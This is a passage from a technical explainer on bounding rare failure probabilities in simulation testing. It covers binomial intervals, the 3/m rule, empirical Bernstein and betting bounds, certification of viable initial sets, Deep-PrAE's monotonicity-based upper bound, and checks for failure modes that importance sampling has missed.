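In the running example, this is 12 percentage points for 10,000 runs. The tester cannot check the limit without knowing μ, and Bai and Lam point out that using the observed number of failures instead is circular. If no run fails, the normal interval contains only zero.

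The exact binomial interval avoids this. Its upper limit is the failure probability at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the probability at which that number or more would occur 2.5% of the time. For 16 failures in 10,000 runs, the interval is 0.0009 to 0.0026. Its true confidence level is never below the stated one, but the interval is somewhat wider than necessary because failures come in whole numbers. A tester who stops after a set number of failures needs a different exact formula, which Bai and Lam also give. Neither formula works for importance sampling, where failures have unequal weights.

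### The 3/m rule

Nominal runs provide a simple bound on what the other components have missed. Before the final test, the tester fixes a region R that contains the known failures, such as all disturbances above 2.5. Let ν be the nominal probability of the failures outside R. The chance that m independent nominal runs all miss those failures is

(1 − ν)ᵐ ≤ exp(−mν).

If ν is 3/m or more, the chance that none of the m runs fails outside R is at most exp(−3), just under 5%. So if none does, the tester can say with 95% confidence that ν is below 3/m.

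With 1,000 nominal runs, the bound is 0.003. This is 13 times the probability of the left mode and almost twice the total failure probability, so we can learn very little from the absence of left-hand failures.

The tester has to fix R without looking at these runs. Otherwise, the tester could draw R around every failure in them, and none would lie outside it.

To show that the missed probability is less than a tenth of μ, the tester needs m = 30/μ nominal runs, or about 19,000 in the running example. Plain Monte Carlo with that many runs would already estimate μ with a relative standard error of 18%. For a failure probability of one in a million, the tester needs 30 million runs. Importance sampling needs few runs to measure the known modes, but ruling out unknown ones by random testing still takes about as many runs as plain Monte Carlo.

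### The empirical Bernstein bound

Another approach is to bound μ directly from the weighted runs. Each run contributes its importance weight if it fails and zero if it is safe. A nominal share a keeps every contribution between 0 and B = 1/a. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved an inequality for values between 0 and 1. Multiplying through by B gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

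μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7B ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the contributions. The inequality holds at any sample size. It also allows independent runs from different distributions, so it covers mixtures with fixed sample counts.

At 95% confidence, the square-root term is 2.7 standard errors. The last term depends on the range of the weights and not on how much they varied in the sample. With 10% nominal runs, B is 10, and for 10,000 runs the range term is

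7 × 10 × ln(40)/(3 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0086.

This is more than five times the failure probability. Even for a mixture that covers both modes and has a relative standard error of 2.0%, the upper bound is about 0.0103. The square-root term contributes less than 0.0001 of that.

The constant 7/3 is the sum of 1/3 and 2. If the tester knew the true variance, an older result called Bennett's inequality would give the same formula with 1/3 in place of 7/3. The additional 2 allows for the possibility that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one.

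A valid bound needs some such term because a sample can miss a failure mode entirely. Suppose a system has an unseen mode with probability 0.001, where every failure has a weight of 10. The 1,000 nominal runs would miss it 37% of the time. A bound that holds in 95% of tests therefore has to allow for such a mode in most of the tests that miss it.

The range term also brings back the large sample sizes that importance sampling was meant to avoid. With B = 10, reducing the term to a tenth of μ takes about 860/μ runs, while plain Monte Carlo needs 100/μ runs for a relative standard error of 10%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a defensive mixture to estimate how often language models make rare errors. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one error in 100,000 runs. With a 10% nominal share, the range term alone would exceed that error rate until the sample reached 8.6 million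 runs. By the 3/m rule, 300,000 nominal runs without an error would be enough to certify the same rate.

#### Tighter bounds from the same runs

The tester can do better by treating known and unknown failures separately. Among disturbances above 2.5, no weight in the 9,000-and-1,000 test exceeds 0.055, so the empirical Bernstein inequality gives a tight bound for that region. Nominal runs then bound the failure probability outside it. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the tester allows each bound a 2.5% chance of error, which raises the nominal bound from 3/m to 3.7/m.

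*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) offers another improvement. Its intervals are tighter than those from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the values, and some versions remain valid whenever the tester chooses to stop. To test a candidate value u, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and multiplies it after every run by

1 + λ(u − Zᵢ),

where Zᵢ is the run's contribution and λ is a bet size fixed beforehand, small enough to keep the money positive. If μ is u or more, the game never favours the gambler, so the money reaches 20 dollars with probability at most 1/20. The lowest u at which it does reach 20 dollars is a 95% upper bound on μ.

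The table gives one-sided bounds for a typical test in which no run fails on the left. The bet size is 0.09.

| Method | 95% upper bound on μ |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.0014 |
| Betting | 0.0047 |
| Separate bounds inside and outside R | 0.0052 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.010 |
| Hoeffding | 0.12 |
| Exact binomial, 10,000 nominal runs with 16 failures | 0.0024 |

The true value is 0.00158, so only the normal approximation is wrong. Plain Monte Carlo gives the lowest valid bound, even though its estimate has a standard error of 25%. All 10,000 of its runs can detect an unknown mode, compared with 1,000 in the mixture.

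### Certifying viable initial sets

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, apply the empirical Bernstein bound to control systems. A viable initial set is a set of starting states from which a controlled system meets its specification. Engineers often compute such a set from a simplified model, so some of its states may fail under more realistic dynamics. The random input is the starting state, and μ is the probability that a state drawn from the set leads to a failure. The method has four steps:

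1. Simulate selected starting states and fit a Gaussian process to the pass or fail results. Most new states lie where the model is uncertain and close to the predicted failure boundary, but some are random.
2. Enclose the predicted failures in a polytope, a region with flat sides, and use a distribution over it as a proposal.
3. Mix this proposal with the nominal distribution.
4. Draw new runs from the mixture and compute the empirical Bernstein bound.

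The theorem as printed puts the range term under the square root, but the proof gives the formula above.

In the experiments, a single polytope encloses all the predicted failures. If a system has several modes, that polytope also includes the safe states between them, which wastes runs. Dietrich and colleagues suggest fitting one polytope to each cluster when the failures are scattered. The bound remains valid even if the polytope misses a mode, because the bound relies only on the nominal share.

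One benchmark is a car braking behind another. The candidate set is based on a car that can decelerate at 8 metres per second squared, and the test reduces this to 3. The failure probability, estimated from 100 million nominal runs, is 0.00845. Dietrich and colleagues compared their bound with an exact binomial bound from plain Monte Carlo. The gap between their bound and the true value shrank roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of runs, while the gap for the binomial bound shrank roughly as 1/√N and fluctuated more.

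Dietrich and colleagues derive the faster rate for an ideal case in which the variance approaches zero. But a mixture that includes nominal runs always produces some safe ones, so its variance stays positive. Once N is large enough for the square-root term to exceed the range term, this gap also shrinks as 1/√N.

The other benchmark is a quadrotor with 12 state variables, which must stay above 0.92 metres after the first second and below 1.5 metres throughout a five-second flight. The Gaussian process missed some failures, so the test used 85% nominal runs. With a million runs and a confidence level of 99.9999%, the importance sampling bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, compared with a reference value of about 0.0137.

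Failures in both benchmarks are common enough for plain Monte Carlo to work well. In the quadrotor test, the range term is about 0.00004, which is negligible compared with 0.0137. If the failure probability were one in a million, the same term would be 40 times the failure probability. The study shows that the bound works for failure probabilities near 1%, but not that it can certify very small ones with a reasonable amount of computation.

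### Deep-PrAE's conservative upper bound

To get a tight bound for rare failures, the tester needs to know something about the failure region that random runs cannot show. Deep-PrAE relies on monotonicity. The running example is not monotone as a whole, but the assumption can apply separately on each side of the origin. Safe runs at −3.4 and 2.9 would then prove that every disturbance between them is safe. All the failures must lie outside that interval, so

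μ ≤ P(x < −3.4) + P(x > 2.9) ≈ 0.0022.

This is 39% above the true value and took only two simulations. If the tester then simulates 10,000 runs from a mixture that covers both modes, with 10% of the runs drawn from the nominal distribution, the empirical Bernstein bound falls to about 0.0017. Weights near 10 occur only among disturbances already known to be safe, so B falls from 10 to 0.023.

With more disturbances, each safe run rules out failures in the box between itself and the origin. Deep-PrAE adjusts its neural network's threshold until everything the network classifies as safe lies inside these boxes. The remaining region is an outer approximation that contains every failure, and Deep-PrAE estimates its probability using the mixture centred on its dominating points. This estimate needs no simulations, because the network classifies each draw as safe or failing.

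The result is on average at least μ even if the network is poor, although a poor network makes it much too high. It is still an estimate of an upper bound, so the tester has to add a margin for sampling error. The margin can be small because the dominating points limit the weights.

Arief and colleagues first tested Deep-PrAE on a system with two disturbances and failure probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴. A cross-entropy proposal with one Gaussian missed a mode and gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with a reported relative error below 5%. Deep-PrAE used samples from the same search and still gave valid upper bounds. Using the boxes directly, without a network, also gave valid bounds, but it produced 64 dominating points instead of two, and bounds up to 100 times higher than Deep-PrAE's. In a ten-step random walk, where the assumption clearly holds, Deep-PrAE's bounds were at most 2.5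 times the true value.

Deep-PrAE was also tested on a car following a lead car whose driver makes 15 random throttle changes in a minute. It needed about 1,000 simulations and 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, compared with an estimated 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. The evidence for monotonicity here was a set of two-dimensional plots covering five of the 15 throttle changes. These plots cannot rule out an exception elsewhere, and an exception could make the upper bound too low. Plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes, so the bound could not be checked against a known crash rate.

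Deep-PrAE also needs light-tailed disturbances with a known distribution, and the tester must know which direction makes each disturbance worse. If both directions can cause failures, 20 disturbances have about a million combinations of signs, and each combination needs its own safe runs. In the 2025 talk *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief says the outer approximation becomes loose in high dimensions and may be hard to guarantee. Arief recommends the method when an upper bound is enough, but not when the tester needs an accurate estimate.

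### Checks for missed modes

Most testers cannot prove that their system is monotone. They can still run checks that may expose a missing mode, although passing those checks does not prove that they have found every mode.

**Independent restarts** repeat the whole procedure, including the search, with new random numbers. They detect modes that the search finds only some of the time. In the running example with the rescaled score, a cross-entropy search with 100 runs per round lost the left mode in its first round 67% of the time. Ten restarts would all lose it in the first round only about 2% of the time. If a search always misses the same mode, the estimates from its restarts will be similar but wrong, as the improved cross-entropy method's estimates were for the two masses on springs.

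When restarts or methods disagree, the higher estimate usually deserves more attention. A missed mode makes an estimate too low in nearly every run, but an unbiased, nonnegative estimate can exceed k times μ with probability at most 1/k. In the car-following test, two methods gave higher crash rates than the others, which Arief and colleagues took as evidence that the lower estimates had missed failures. The 1/k bound also gives a 95% lower confidence bound of μ̂/20 for any proposal that satisfies the coverage condition, so it is easier to certify that a system is dangerous than that it is safe.

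**Disjoint pilot searches** use separate runs and preferably different algorithms. The tester calculates the weights of one search's failures under the mixture fitted to the other, which needs no new simulations. In the running example, a failure at −3.5 would have a weight of 3.27 million under the proposal centred at 3. The overlap between the searches also gives a rough count of the modes. If one search finds five and another finds four, with three in common, the estimated total is 5 × 4/3, or about seven. This assumes that all modes are equally easy to find. Both searches are likely to miss hard ones, so the true number may be higher.

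Estimates per mode show how much of the evidence for each mode comes from only a few failures. They can also reveal an imbalance that isn't visible in the total. If a controller treats left and right alike, falls in the two directions must be equally probable, so an estimate with almost all the probability on one side must be wrong. Without such a symmetry, this check only helps with modes the tester has already found.

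**Comparing the estimate with plain Monte Carlo at an easier threshold** can detect a mode before any run reaches it. Suppose the tester counts every run with a score of 2 or less, which in the running example means a disturbance above 1 or below −1.5. About 22.5% of the 1,000 nominal runs should qualify. The 9,000 runs centred at 3 would usually give an estimate of about 15.9%, because they almost never go below −1.5. The gap is nearly five standard errors, and the tester can find it without new simulations if the severity scores were saved.

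Comparing the mixture estimate with plain Monte Carlo at an easier threshold can reveal a missing mode only if that mode contributes noticeably to the failure probability there. In Breitung's system where two failure regions move at different speeds as the threshold changes, the mode that accounts for 99.9% of μ contributes less than 0.1% of the probability when the threshold is 0.4. An estimate from a proposal that missed this mode would still agree almost perfectly with plain Monte Carlo at that threshold. Comparing several thresholds helps, but plain Monte Carlo becomes too noisy as the threshold approaches zero.

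*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) assesses reliability from the observed weights alone and replaces the largest weights with more stable values. The reliability check can show that a component is too narrow and that the variance may be infinite. Like the effective sample size, it cannot detect a failure mode that no sample has reached.

### The simulator and the nominal distribution

All these estimates and bounds describe failures in the simulator under the chosen nominal distribution. If the disturbance in the running example really has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability is 0.0039, about 2.5 times higher. A 95% interval based on a relative standard error of 2% does not account for the wrong standard deviation. The tester can recalculate the estimate for another nominal distribution without new simulations by changing the numerator of each weight,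 but the old limit on the weights may no longer apply.

More runs cannot correct a simulator that leaves out a real cause of failure, such as ice on a sensor. DNV's article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* says that the guarantee depends on a sufficiently realistic simulator or physical test, an appropriate nominal distribution, and the statistical conditions behind the bound. DNV, an assurance company that employs a co-author of the viable-initial-sets study, recommends stating these assumptions in the safety case so that others can challenge and update them.
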